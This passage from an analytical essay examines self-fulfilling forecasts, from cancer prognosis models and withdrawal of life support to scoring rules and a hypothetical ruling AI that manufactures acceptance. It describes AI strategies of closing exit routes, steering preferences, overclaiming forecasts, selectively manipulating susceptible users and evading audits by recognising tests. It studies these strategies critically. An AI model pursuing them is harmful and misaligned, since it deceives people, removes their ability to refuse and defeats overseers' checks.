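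Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. If treatment never lowers the chance of the outcome in either group, the AUC can't fall. This is because the hospital either starts treating the group with the higher predicted chance or stops treating the group with the lower one, and both changes tend to widen the gap between them. If a hospital that used to treat everyone stops treating a group that benefited, it harms those patients, and the same change can raise the AUC.

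The AUC can also rise because patients benefit. If the hospital used to treat no one and now treats the patients with good prospects, those patients live longer, which widens the gap between them and the others. The AUC can also fall because patients benefit, as when a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and preventive drugs bring their risk closer to everyone else's. In simulations, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Because the simulations used no patient records, they show that the problem could arise under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

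### What calibration after deployment reveals

The hospital could have spotted the problem by checking the model's calibration, since the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study the general case of a model that was calibrated on past records and that doctors then use to decide whom to treat. They prove that such a model stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it did not affect the outcome.

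If the model's prediction of a group's survival rate was correct both before and after deployment, the rate didn't change. So if doctors changed that group's treatment, the change must have had no effect on survival. The researchers conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this way is useless for deciding whom to treat.

Suppose a ruling AI's plans change how many people in a province accept its rule. If its forecast matches the new figure, it can't also match the old one. An AI that cites the accuracy of its forecasts since taking power must therefore admit that either its plans made no difference to acceptance or its forecasts were wrong about how many people accepted its rule before those plans.

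### Deaths that confirm a prognosis

Hospitals face a version of this problem when they withdraw life support. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery unclear. In most of these deaths, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor recovery. The rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited their treatment.

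The researchers asked 38 experts to review these cases in small groups and estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more in 913 cases, or 64 percent, and every reviewer did in 227. Most of these chances were slim, and only 203 cases had any estimate of 10 percent or more. But doctors who see such deaths may take them all as confirming the prognosis.

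Nobody can check the experts' estimates. The experts also knew how the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where deaths of this kind seemed to confirm the prognosis. Without their estimates, though, the share of the whole group with good prospects could be anywhere from 26 percent, if none of the 1,431 would have recovered, to 86 percent, if all of them would have.

### Two identical districts

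An AI can make a forecast come true by closing a departure office, as the hospital did through its decisions about radiotherapy. Suppose two districts have 1,000 people each, and 600 in each would stay under the AI's rule if they could leave. Nobody can leave without a permit from their district's departure office. The AI forecasts that everyone in the first district will stay, so it closes the office there to save money. It forecasts that 600 people in the second district will stay, so it keeps that office open. It announces neither forecast.

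| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay if leaving were possible | 600 | 600 |
| Forecast | 1,000 | 600 |
| Departure office | Closed | Open |
| Residents a year later | 1,000 | 600 |

Both forecasts are exactly right, but closing one office created the difference between the districts that the AI seems to have detected. If both offices had stayed open, its forecasts would have been no better than chance at separating people who stay from people who leave (an AUC of 0.50). Closing one office raises the AUC to 0.81. Unlike the cancer model's forecasts, the AI's would also pass a calibration test a year later. Only figures from before the closure could show that the difference did not exist already, and a new ruler may not have those figures.

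The first district's register lists 1,000 residents but doesn't show which 400 would have left. Mertens describes the same difficulty with two coma patients, Avery and Blake, who die after doctors act on a poor prognosis and withdraw life support. Avery would have died anyway, while Blake would have recovered. Mertens calls both prognoses self-fulfilling prophecies. Avery's was "operative" because it changed only how the death came about, and Blake's was "transformative" because it changed the outcome. On the stricter definition that Merton and Kopec use, only Blake's prognosis was self-fulfilling. Mertens wants to count both because doctors usually can't tell which kind of case they had. Most mistaken predictions are eventually discovered, but here the patient's death removes the evidence that the prognosis was wrong.

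The mistake can also spread to other districts. Fybish and Susnjak note that a bank's later data may include only the loans its model approved. The AI's later data from the first district will likewise include no departures. If the district has many farmers, a model retrained on this data may learn that farmers never leave, forecast that everyone in other farming districts will stay, and recommend closing their offices too.

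### Spending so that acceptance pays

The AI can make refusal difficult without closing any offices. Suppose it runs a network of clinics alongside those of the old health ministry, and patients go where the doctors are. If the AI forecasts that 80 percent of people will register with its clinics, it gives them 80 percent of the health budget, the doctors move to where the money is, and 80 percent of people register. A forecast of 30 percent would have come true in the same way. Every possible forecast is therefore a fixed point, meaning that acting on it makes it true, even though no patient has heard one.

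Mertens draws a real-world parallel with the treatment of deafness. When people regard deafness as a defect to be fixed, more deaf children receive implants. The deaf population shrinks, schools for deaf pupils close and fewer people learn to sign. Life without an implant becomes harder, which seems to confirm that deafness was a serious disability. It takes many operations to have this effect. Mertens adds that the process can also run the other way. On Martha's Vineyard, where hearing people also signed, deafness was regarded as an ordinary trait.

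People also benefit from accepting a good government, and nobody would blame an AI for winning them over by running hospitals well. The clinic example is harder to judge because the budget is fixed. Every doctor the AI hires is one the ministry loses, so the AI's clinics improve partly by making the ministry's worse. A patient may register because the AI's clinic is excellent or because the ministry's has no doctor left, and the registration figures will look the same in either case.

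*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a model that estimates what will happen after each prediction it could make. In the paper's experiments, choosing the prediction most likely to come true could greatly improve accuracy. Changing only the decision rule could make the same model choose the prediction most likely to bring about a particular outcome.

Suppose an AI builds nothing in a town it expects to refuse its authority, and 80 percent of residents then refuse. If it expects them to accept, it builds a hospital and 70 percent accept. An AI that chooses the most accurate forecast will predict refusal, because that forecast is right about 80 percent of residents rather than 70. An AI that maximises acceptance will predict acceptance, which raises acceptance from 20 to 70 percent. Both forecasts are right about most people, so accuracy is a poor guide to what the system is doing.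 *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) concludes more generally that institutions should treat a prediction as an intervention and judge it by its effects.

### Shaping what people see and want

People who would lose little by refusing may still come to want what the AI predicts they will want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this possibility in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users who chose items from lists a recommender system showed them. The users' tastes drifted towards what they expected to be offered, since it is convenient to like what is available. Some tastes also made users' choices more predictable, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them.

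One recommender maximised engagement with the next choice. Another used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to maximise long-term engagement, and it drove users' tastes into one small region. The second recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the first. But judged by the tastes users had at the beginning, the second scored −0.08 and the first scored 1.99.

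The researchers then trained a long-run recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score was lower, at 5.28, but it scored 6.21 when judged by users' initial tastes. The researchers had designed the simulation so that steering users' tastes would be rewarded, so the results demonstrate that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is in real systems. An AI that chose a country's news and school lessons to maximise approval over ten years would have a similar incentive, because changing what people want from a government might be easier than providing what they wanted at first.

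The instruction to satisfy people's preferences becomes ambiguous when an AI can change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends a standard model of decision-making so that an AI's actions can change how a person evaluates those actions. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believed them, he would always want to see them, so no policy is best by both his current and his later preferences.

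Suppose the AI tries to satisfy whatever wants Bob has at each moment. It loses 100 points for showing him the first conspiracy theory, because he still dislikes them, and gains 100 for each later one, because he has come to like them. If the AI plans at least three rounds ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob. More generally, the paper proves that an AI that plans far enough ahead will choose to change a person irreversibly if the changed person would be more satisfied in the long run than the original person could ever be.

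Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose wants should count, and all have serious flaws. The table shows what five of them imply for Bob.

| Wants that the AI serves | What the AI does | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's wants at each moment | Converts him if it plans three or more rounds ahead | Rewards changing people who are hard to please |
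| His final wants | Converts him even if there is only one round | Ignores what he wanted before |
| His initial wants | Leaves him alone, but keeps him converted if he began as a believer | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| The wants he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up improvements that the AI could have helped him make |
| Every set of wants he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits no action at all |

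We can't tell from the mathematics which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story, in which the influence seems welcome. If Bob had been a reluctant reader and the AI had taught him to love novels, many of us would agree with the later Bob.

Suppose a woman wants to vote on how her town is run. For five years the AI makes the town's decisions competently and shows her mostly news of botched elections elsewhere, and by the end she would rather not have to vote. The AI could truthfully say it was giving her what she wanted whether it restored the vote, which she wanted at first, or abolished it, which she wants now. Whether wants shaped this way can justify the AI's authority is a separate moral question. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering"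 for a system that builds its own objectives into its users' wants while seeming to serve them.

Language models can learn related behaviour from feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to hide the failure or talk users out of the trip. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to recognise them and treated nearly everyone else normally. An auditor who tested a ruling AI on typical citizens could miss this kind of selective manipulation.

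The evidence on real people is more modest. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a finding that advice systems with hidden incentives can shift users' beliefs in the short term. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study found that training a model with ten times the computing power made it only about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive, and studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. But nobody has tested an AI with years of control over a country's schools and news.

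### Planning that leaves refusal possible

Every government plans around how many people it expects to comply. A tax authority that expects 95 percent of people to pay on time hires enough inspectors to deal with the other 5 percent, and this isn't manipulation. A ruling AI could claim to be just as prudent when it closes an office that it expects nobody to use.

A wrong forecast is easier to detect when acting on it still allows a different outcome. If a tax authority expects almost everyone to pay and only 80 percent do, it will notice the missing money. If the AI staffs an appeals office for 300 cases a month and 900 arrive, there will be a queue. But if it closes the office because it expects few appeals, nobody will know how many people would have appealed. Withdrawing life support can likewise hide a wrong prognosis. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a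 review of research on severe brain injury, mentions patients who recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal so that the patients could donate organs.

Even when a departure office is open, understaffing it can make a forecast of consent come true. Suppose the AI forecasts that 950 of a district's 1,000 people will stay, so it gives the office enough staff to issue 50 permits a year. Four hundred people apply, 50 leave, and 950 remain, as forecast. The only sign of the error is a waiting list of 350 people. Under this kind of planning, people can still refuse the AI's authority only if the AI keeps the list and hires more staff when it grows.

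Money and persuasion raise the same issue less clearly. A farmer can refuse the AI's land registry if another registry will protect his title, but he can hardly refuse if he would lose the farm. Persuasion is even harder to judge, because every government influences what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through dealing with tools and institutions, and notes that societies deliberately encourage tolerance and discourage smoking. It proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI may shift people's preferences, relative to a baseline policy. An AI ruler could meet these limits and still be people's only source of information, so it seems at least as important that they can get news and schooling the AI doesn't control.

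Governments sometimes have good reasons to remove the chance to refuse. Many make employers deduct income tax from wages, so that employees can't decline to pay. This may be excellent policy, but a finance minister who cited the resulting payment rate as proof that people pay gladly would be making the AI's mistake. The tax can be justified in other ways, such as by the hospitals it pays for. An AI that bases its authority on people's acceptance has more to lose by closing the departure office. If the office stays open and only a dozen people a year use it, the AI has better evidence of acceptance than it would if the office were closed.

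## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy is led to say

An AI that inflates its forecasts or closes departure offices may be trying to hold on to power, or it may be trying only to forecast accurately. When forecasts affect outcomes, the usual ways of rewarding accuracy also reward making people easier to predict, and people are easiest to predict when they all do the same thing. This incentive can also arise for "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, which some AI safety researchers have proposed because they expect them to be safer than AIs that pursue goals in the world.

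### Why honesty normally pays

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by reporting something other than what it believes, and strictly proper if it should always expect to do worse. Squared loss, where a lower number is better, is strictly proper. Suppose the AI believes that each person has a 70 percent chance of accepting its rule, and it reports *q*. Its expected loss per person is

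0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)².

The 0.21 reflects disagreement among people, and the AI's report can't change it. The other term is zero only if the AI reports 70 percent, so the AI scores best by reporting honestly.

This argument assumes that the 70 percent stays the same whatever the AI reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that a 1956 paper by McCarthy states it openly. A ruling AI's public forecast violates it. If a share *R* of people accept after a forecast of *p*, the expected loss per person is

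*R*(1 − *R*) + (*p* − *R*)².

The AI can now also reduce the first term by moving *R* towards 0 or 1. In performative prediction, this is called steering, as distinct from learning.

### A false forecast with the best score

In the country where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all come true, the three do not all have the same squared loss. The table also includes two false forecasts.

| Forecast | People who accept | Loss from disagreement | Loss from error | Total |
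|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by forecasting that everyone will accept its authority, although 5.4 percent of people then refuse. Compared with a true forecast of 90 percent, this overclaim adds 0.003 to the AI's penalty for error but removes 0.039 because people are less divided. The 60 percent forecast is as true as the other two fixed points but has by far the worst score in the table, because it leaves the country divided.

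An AI that aims only for accuracy has no preference between being accepted and being refused. Suppose a second country is the mirror image of the first, so that its people respond to forecasts of refusal exactly as the first country's people respond to forecasts of acceptance. Forecasts of 10, 40 and 90 percent acceptance would come true there, but the best-scoring forecast is that nobody will accept, after which only 5.4 percent do. The AI would make that forecast even though it would lose power by making it.

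How much the AI overclaims depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast of 100 percent would carry an infinite penalty if even one person refused. On the original curve, the AI's best forecast under this rule is about 97 percent, and 94 percent of people then accept.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital example in which rewarding a forecaster for accuracy leads to avoidable deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the chance is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it, so no forecast can be correct. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, the highest that does not trigger the care. Its expected squared loss is 0.13. Any higher forecast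 would trigger care that would save most of these patients, but its expected loss would be at least 0.41.

### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that examples like these exist for every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 100 percent. In each case, there is a population in which that fixed point is the only true forecast and some false forecast scores better. This can happen even if each extra percentage point in the forecast raises acceptance by less than a point. That was true in the country where retraining raised acceptance from 30 to 60 percent, and a forecast of 100 percent still had a lower loss there than the only true forecast.

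They also show that if nature draws a smooth response function at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. Calculus shows why. With squared loss, the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 100 percent, satisfies

*p* − *R*(*p*) = *R*′(*p*)(*p* − ½),

where *R*′(*p*) is the slope of the response function. The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if people don't respond to small changes in the forecast or the forecast is exactly one half. If people follow forecasts, the AI exaggerates the majority. If they defy forecasts, it understates the majority, which makes the majority larger. Either way, it pushes people towards agreement.

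The equation also limits the error to half the slope. The polling experiment by Rothschild and Malhotra suggested a slope of about 0.135, which would allow an error of at most about seven percentage points. In the hypothetical country with that slope, only a forecast of 57.3 percent would come true. The best-scoring forecast is 58.7 percent, and 57.5 percent of people then accept the AI's authority. The AI overstates acceptance by 1.2 points and raises it by only 0.2. An AI that can influence people only by publishing a number therefore has little reason to steer them for the sake of accuracy. It has much more reason if people use the number to decide whether resistance is safe, or if the AI can close offices and move budgets to fit its forecast.

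Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with randomly generated linear responses to the forecasts. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. These are distances between whole sets of probabilities, so they are not directly comparable to errors in a single percentage. Real populations may also respond much less than in these simulations.

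### Changing the scoring rule

If there are only two outcomes, such as accepting and refusing, a different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score for a forecast of *p* that turns out to be correct. The equation for the best forecast then becomes

*p* − *R*(*p*) = *R*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*)/*G*″(*p*).

For squared loss, the fraction at the end is *p* − ½. If *G* is *e* to the power *Kp*, the fraction is 1/*K*, so a large *K* makes the error tiny.

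Keeping the error within one point on the three-fixed-point curve would require a *K* of about 55, which would make the rewards very uneven. A small mistake near two-thirds would reduce the forecaster's reward about 10,000 times as much as the same mistake near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this kind of accuracy has a similar imbalance, and they warn that an AI trained on such a rule might forecast badly where mistakes reduce its reward only slightly.

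Even if this repair worked perfectly, the AI would still prefer some true forecasts to others. An exponential rule gives the highest true forecast the best score, so the AI would forecast consent just above 90 percent. If the designer wrote the same rule in terms of refusal, the AI would forecast consent just below 10 percent. The seemingly minor choice between scoring consent and scoring refusal would therefore decide whether the country accepted its ruler.

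With three or more possible outcomes, such as people accepting the AI's rule, refusing it or leaving the country, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every population with a given level of responsiveness to forecasts. The proof constructs a population in which misreporting the probabilities in one direction shifts the real probabilities in another, towards values where forecasts score better. When forecasts have only a weak influence on people, the unavoidable error is roughly proportional to that influence.

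Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the forecast's error and ignoring how much people disagree. The scorer has to estimate the error from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If a survey of *n* people finds that a share *s* accept after a forecast of *p*, the estimate is

(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtraction corrects for the survey's sampling error. In a survey of 1,000 people that finds 60 percent acceptance, it is only 0.00024. This seems a better fix for a ruler's forecast than the exponential rule, since a government can easily survey thousands of people. It would not work for a forecast of whether there will be a revolution this year, because that has a single outcome. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all have zero error, so the AI would no longer gain by overclaiming but would still have to choose among them.

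### Four oracles in a simulation

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compared four simple oracles in a simulation. Each repeatedly forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depends partly on its forecast. Forecasts of −2 and 4 are correct on average, but outcomes vary much more around 4. Forecasts very close to 2.5 are always exactly right. These represent cheating, where an oracle succeeds by hacking the test or tricking the people who read its answers.

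| Oracle | Where it ends up | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence and forecasts the average of past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Tries 11 forecasts, then repeats the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| Tries 101 forecasts, then repeats the best | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Learns only from occasions when its answer is erased | 1 | 0, apart from random variation |

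The first oracle, which resembles an AI that republishes its survey results, does not try to influence anything. It still changes the outcome a great deal, and its forecasts are less accurate after they settle than while it is learning. The second and third oracles have the same goal and method, and the third learns to cheat only because it has more answers to choose from. A ruling AI that could word its announcement in a million ways would have far more chances to find an answer that lets it cheat.

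The fourth design is called a counterfactual oracle. On a random tenth of occasions, the system erases its answer before anyone sees it and sends out a zero instead. The system is scored only on these occasions, so it can't raise its score by influencing people. Its answer of 1 is an estimate of what happens when nobody sees the forecast, and may be wrong about what happens when people do see it.

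The design also assumes that the oracle optimizes its score on each question separately. Otherwise it could use one answer to make later questions easier. If a ruling AI's officials had already acted on the forecast, erasing the announcement would not remove the forecast's influence.

### What competition can and can't fix

A government could also ask for conditional forecasts, one for each available policy. If a forecast affects people only through the policy, it has no influence once the policy is fixed. But the forecaster can still influence which policy the government chooses. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. The example also applies to a parliament that wants as many people as possible to accept the AI's rule. Suppose 50 percent would accept it if the appeals offices stayed open and 25 percent if they closed.

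If the AI forecasts honestly, the parliament keeps the offices open and the AI's expected squared loss is 0.25. If it falsely forecasts only 20 percent acceptance with the offices open, the parliament closes them, and the loss falls to about 0.19 because people now disagree less. The AI's forecast for closed offices is exactly right, and nobody can test its false forecast for open offices because the parliament closed them.

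Hudson's solution is to ask at least two AIs and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If the parliament chooses a policy that makes people easier to predict, every AI's own score rises by the same amount, and the gains cancel out. For each policy, the parliament believes the most favourable forecast, then picks the policy that looks best. Suppose both AIs claim that only 20 percent would accept with the offices open. Either could switch to the honest figure of 50 percent, which would persuade the parliament to keep them open. The honest AI's loss would be 0.25 and the other's 0.34, so the honest AI would score 0.09 higher than the other.

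Hudson proves that under this arrangement the parliament always gets its preferred policy, and that the AIs have a strict incentive to be honest about it. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can achieve this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so the parliament would need about 20 comparisons to choose among a million policies.

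In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition learned to push a simulated decision maker towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the chosen action, less accurate about actions in general, and less useful to the decision maker. Models trained to compete did not learn to push the decision maker in this way. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model also removed the behavior from models that had already learned it, faster than training that only took away the incentive.

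Competition leaves several problems unsolved, though. The theorems assume that every AI knows the true probabilities and that the description of each policy includes everything the forecasts could influence. If the parliament asks only whether to keep the appeals offices open, the forecasts might still affect how many staff it hires. For a ruling AI, the most serious problem is that the theorems assume someone else makes the decision. An AI that both forecasts and decides can close the offices no matter how well its rivals forecast.

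Without conditional forecasts, competition doesn't prevent the forecasters from choosing the outcome either. Suppose two competing AIs publish forecasts in the three-fixed-point country, and people respond to the average. If both say 90 percent, one can win by switching to 10, because the average falls to 50 percent and 47.6 percent of people then accept the AI, which is slightly closer to 10 than to 90. If both say 10, switching to 90 would lose for the same reason. Competition would therefore favour 10 percent because of the shape of the response function, not because most people had rejected the AI beforehand.

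Many small forecasters would steer the outcome less than a single large one. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses a prediction market in which each trader has little effect on the published probability. Each trader does best by forecasting almost honestly, so the market settles near a fixed point. Large traders may still gain by moving the outcome, and an AI that publishes the country's only official forecast is like a market with one trader.

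### Does training on past data prevent steering?

Developers could avoid rewarding a forecaster for steering people by training it on historical records, because it can't change what has already happened. Treutlein and Hudson describe what such a model might do once people start reacting to its forecasts. It would adjust its forecast to match the expected outcome, then revise the expected outcome to account for the forecast. Like yearly retraining, this process can settle only at a fixed point, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Training on historical records therefore gives some reason to expect that the AI won't overclaim, but the AI could still produce most of its own acceptance.

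The objection is weaker than it seems, because training on historical data doesn't penalise steering either. Imagine one model that predicts what will happen and another that chooses the forecast that will score best after publication. Both give the same answers on old records, so training can't favour one over the other. They differ only once their forecasts can affect people. Hudson lists this among the ways steering could arise without anyone training for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that developers trying to make models more capable would have no natural incentive to fix a predictor that starts to model the consequences of its own predictions.

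A forecaster in power also keeps learning, and two such forecasters with the same scoring rule and data could learn to publish different forecasts if they update differently. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that learning leads towards fixed points if each update treats the latest outcome as given and only moves the forecast closer to it. If the AI instead tries various forecasts and repeats those that score best, as many reinforcement learning methods do, it learns to publish the best-scoring forecast, even if that forecast overstates consent.

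Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether steering can appear when nobody intends it. They distinguish an incentive that exists, because steering would improve performance, from one that a learning method reveals to the model. In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero. If it deliberately predicted one badly, the other would become perfectly predictable on the next turn. Ordinary training did not lead models to exploit this. They then added an outer loop that trained many models side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. With large groups of models, this often produced models that gave up immediate accuracy to make later predictions easier.

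The outer loop could look like sensible administration in a country ruled by an AI. Suppose each province has its own copy of the forecasting model, and every year the AI replaces the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most accurate ones. A copy that happened to make its province more uniform would score well and spread. This could happen without any copy planning it or any official asking for it.

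Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Adding the outer loop made the system more accurate but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that better forecasters may be more likely to find this strategy. They also tried moving models between copies of the environment so that no model benefited from the changes it had made. This greatly reduced steering in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation, so rotating forecasting models between provinces might not be enough to prevent steering.

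### Three forecasters with similar results

An AI that produces acceptance could be one of three kinds of forecaster. A retrainer republishes the latest survey result and doesn't account for its own influence. An accuracy-seeker publishes the forecast that will have the lowest squared loss. A power-seeker publishes the forecast that will lead the most people to accept its rule. The table shows what each would do in the three-fixed-point country and in its mirror image if the retrainer's first forecast is 65 percent.

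| Forecaster | Original country | Mirror-image country |
|---|---|---|
| Retrainer | Settles at 90%, and 90% accept | Settles at 90%, and 90% accept |
| Accuracy-seeker | Forecasts 100%, and 94.6% accept | Forecasts 0%, and 5.4% accept |
| Power-seeker | Forecasts 100%, and 94.6% accept | Forecasts about 99%, and 92% accept |

In the original country, the accuracy-seeker and the power-seeker publish the same forecast and get the same result, so nobody could tell them apart with a survey of any size. The retrainer reaches almost the same level of acceptance, but anyone who had kept its first few forecasts could distinguish it from the other two.

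The accuracy-seeker and the power-seeker are easy to tell apart in the mirror-image country, where the accuracy-seeker gives up nearly all its support and the power-seeker keeps it. Developers could look for this difference before giving an AI any power, by testing it on simulated populations where forecasting refusal is more accurate than forecasting acceptance. The test would be less convincing if the AI could recognise a simulation, because a power-seeker might then forecast refusal in the test and acceptance in office.

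After it takes office, the AI governs only one country, and officials there can't replace the population with one that responds differently. They could check whether the AI forecasts more consent than it gets, but a power-seeking AI that expected the check could forecast 90 percent every year. That forecast would be true, and an AI that was only retraining on new data, without seeking power, would have ended up making the same one.

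## Telling acceptance that was found from acceptance that was produced

An AI that forecasts 60 percent acceptance, publishes the figure and then finds 60 percent in its survey may argue that the acceptance was already there because the forecast came true. That reasoning works for rain, which a forecast doesn't affect. But a forecast of acceptance can influence the people who hear it, so the survey might have found 60 percent even if far fewer people had accepted the AI beforehand.

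### Why a correct forecast settles so little

The surveys in the two countries looked alike once retraining had settled. In the steady country, 60 percent of people accept the AI's rule whatever forecast it publishes. In the responsive country, baseline acceptance is 30 percent and rises with the forecast *p* according to *R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, so only a forecast of 60 percent comes true. An auditor knows that she is in one of these countries but not which one. The AI forecasts 60 percent, and 600 of the 1,000 people in a survey accept.

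Kopec's likelihood ratio applies here too. It is the probability of the survey result in the steady country divided by its probability in the responsive one. After a forecast of 60 percent, each person she surveys has a 60 percent chance of accepting in either country, so the ratio is 1. If she thought the countries equally likely before the survey, she should still think so afterwards. Ten more years of correct 60 percent forecasts wouldn't change her odds either.

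She would have learned more from a wrong forecast. If the AI had published 70 percent, acceptance would have been 60 percent in the steady country and 65 percent in the responsive one. A survey in which 650 of 1,000 people accepted would then be about 200 times as probable in the responsive country as in the steady one.

The AI might defend its forecast by citing a private survey, taken before anyone heard the figure, in which 59 percent accepted its authority. That survey would be strong evidence for the steady country, and it would be just as strong if the AI had never made a forecast. The forecast's later success adds no further evidence. Forecasts can even become more accurate without any knowledge of the people concerned, as the fixed predictions in Naito and Shirado's experiment did because participants adapted to the payoffs.

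None of this shows that the forecast produced the acceptance. If a forecast moved people only as much as the average poll result did in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment, acceptance in a country with a baseline of 55 percent would rise to about 57 percent, and the AI would be nearly right to say that the acceptance was already there. To show this, it would still need evidence beyond the match between its forecast and its survey.

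### Forecasts that pass every test

More data of the same kind may not help the auditor. Juan Carlos Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an efficient procedure that provably finds calibrated forecasts no matter how the forecasts influence people, even if a small change in the forecast makes their response jump. The 1954 theorem showed only that a correct forecast exists, and it assumed that the response varies continuously with the forecast.

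The procedure makes forecasts one after another and records its errors. It adjusts each new forecast based on how similar forecasts turned out, moving up if they were too low and down if they were too high, and settles on the figure where the past errors balance. Mathematicians had already proved that such methods stay calibrated over time, even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the most damaging outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than that opponent. The finished forecaster picks at random among the rules used along the way and never has to learn the response function.

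The error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. By the paper's bound, about 630,000 forecasts are enough to bring the average forecast within one percentage point of the average outcome, with 95 percent confidence. An AI could reach that number quickly by making a separate forecast for each citizen, but not by publishing one national figure a year, so the theorem matters mainly for rulers that make individual forecasts.

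The same procedure can keep forecasts calibrated within many groups at once, such as farmers, people under 30 and people whose forecast was close to 70 percent. Perdomo describes this property in terms of a test. Suppose an auditor receives two lists of people, each with the AI's forecasts. One list has people's real answers. For the other, a computer has generated the answers at random, so that someone with a forecast of 70 percent has a 70 percent chance of "accepting". If the forecasts are calibrated within enough groups, the auditor cannot tell which list is real using any test from a large collection chosen in advance. Perdomo gives an example in which an observer would be badly wrong to conclude from this that the AI has no influence on the data and is "just a great predictor".

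Suppose the AI has no information that distinguishes one citizen from another, and each person reacts only to the forecast about them. After a forecast of *p*, the chance that the person accepts is *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most one half, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. Any single forecast used for everyone is therefore off by one percentage point. But suppose the AI tosses a fair coin for each citizen and forecasts either 50 percent or slightly more, say 50.001 percent. In the first group 51 percent accept, and in the second about 49 percent, so the average forecast matches the average outcome.

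| Forecast for each person | People who accept | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% or 50.001%, at random | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The forecasts in the middle row pass every test that treats 50 and 50.001 percent as nearly the same forecast. They explain none of the variation between people, since the AI gives almost the same figure to those who accept and those who refuse. Their squared error is as large as any forecaster's could be in this country. The AI could have made nearly everyone accept, or nearly everyone refuse, by forecasting that outcome, but its data look exactly like those of a country where half the people accept and the AI's forecasts influence no one.

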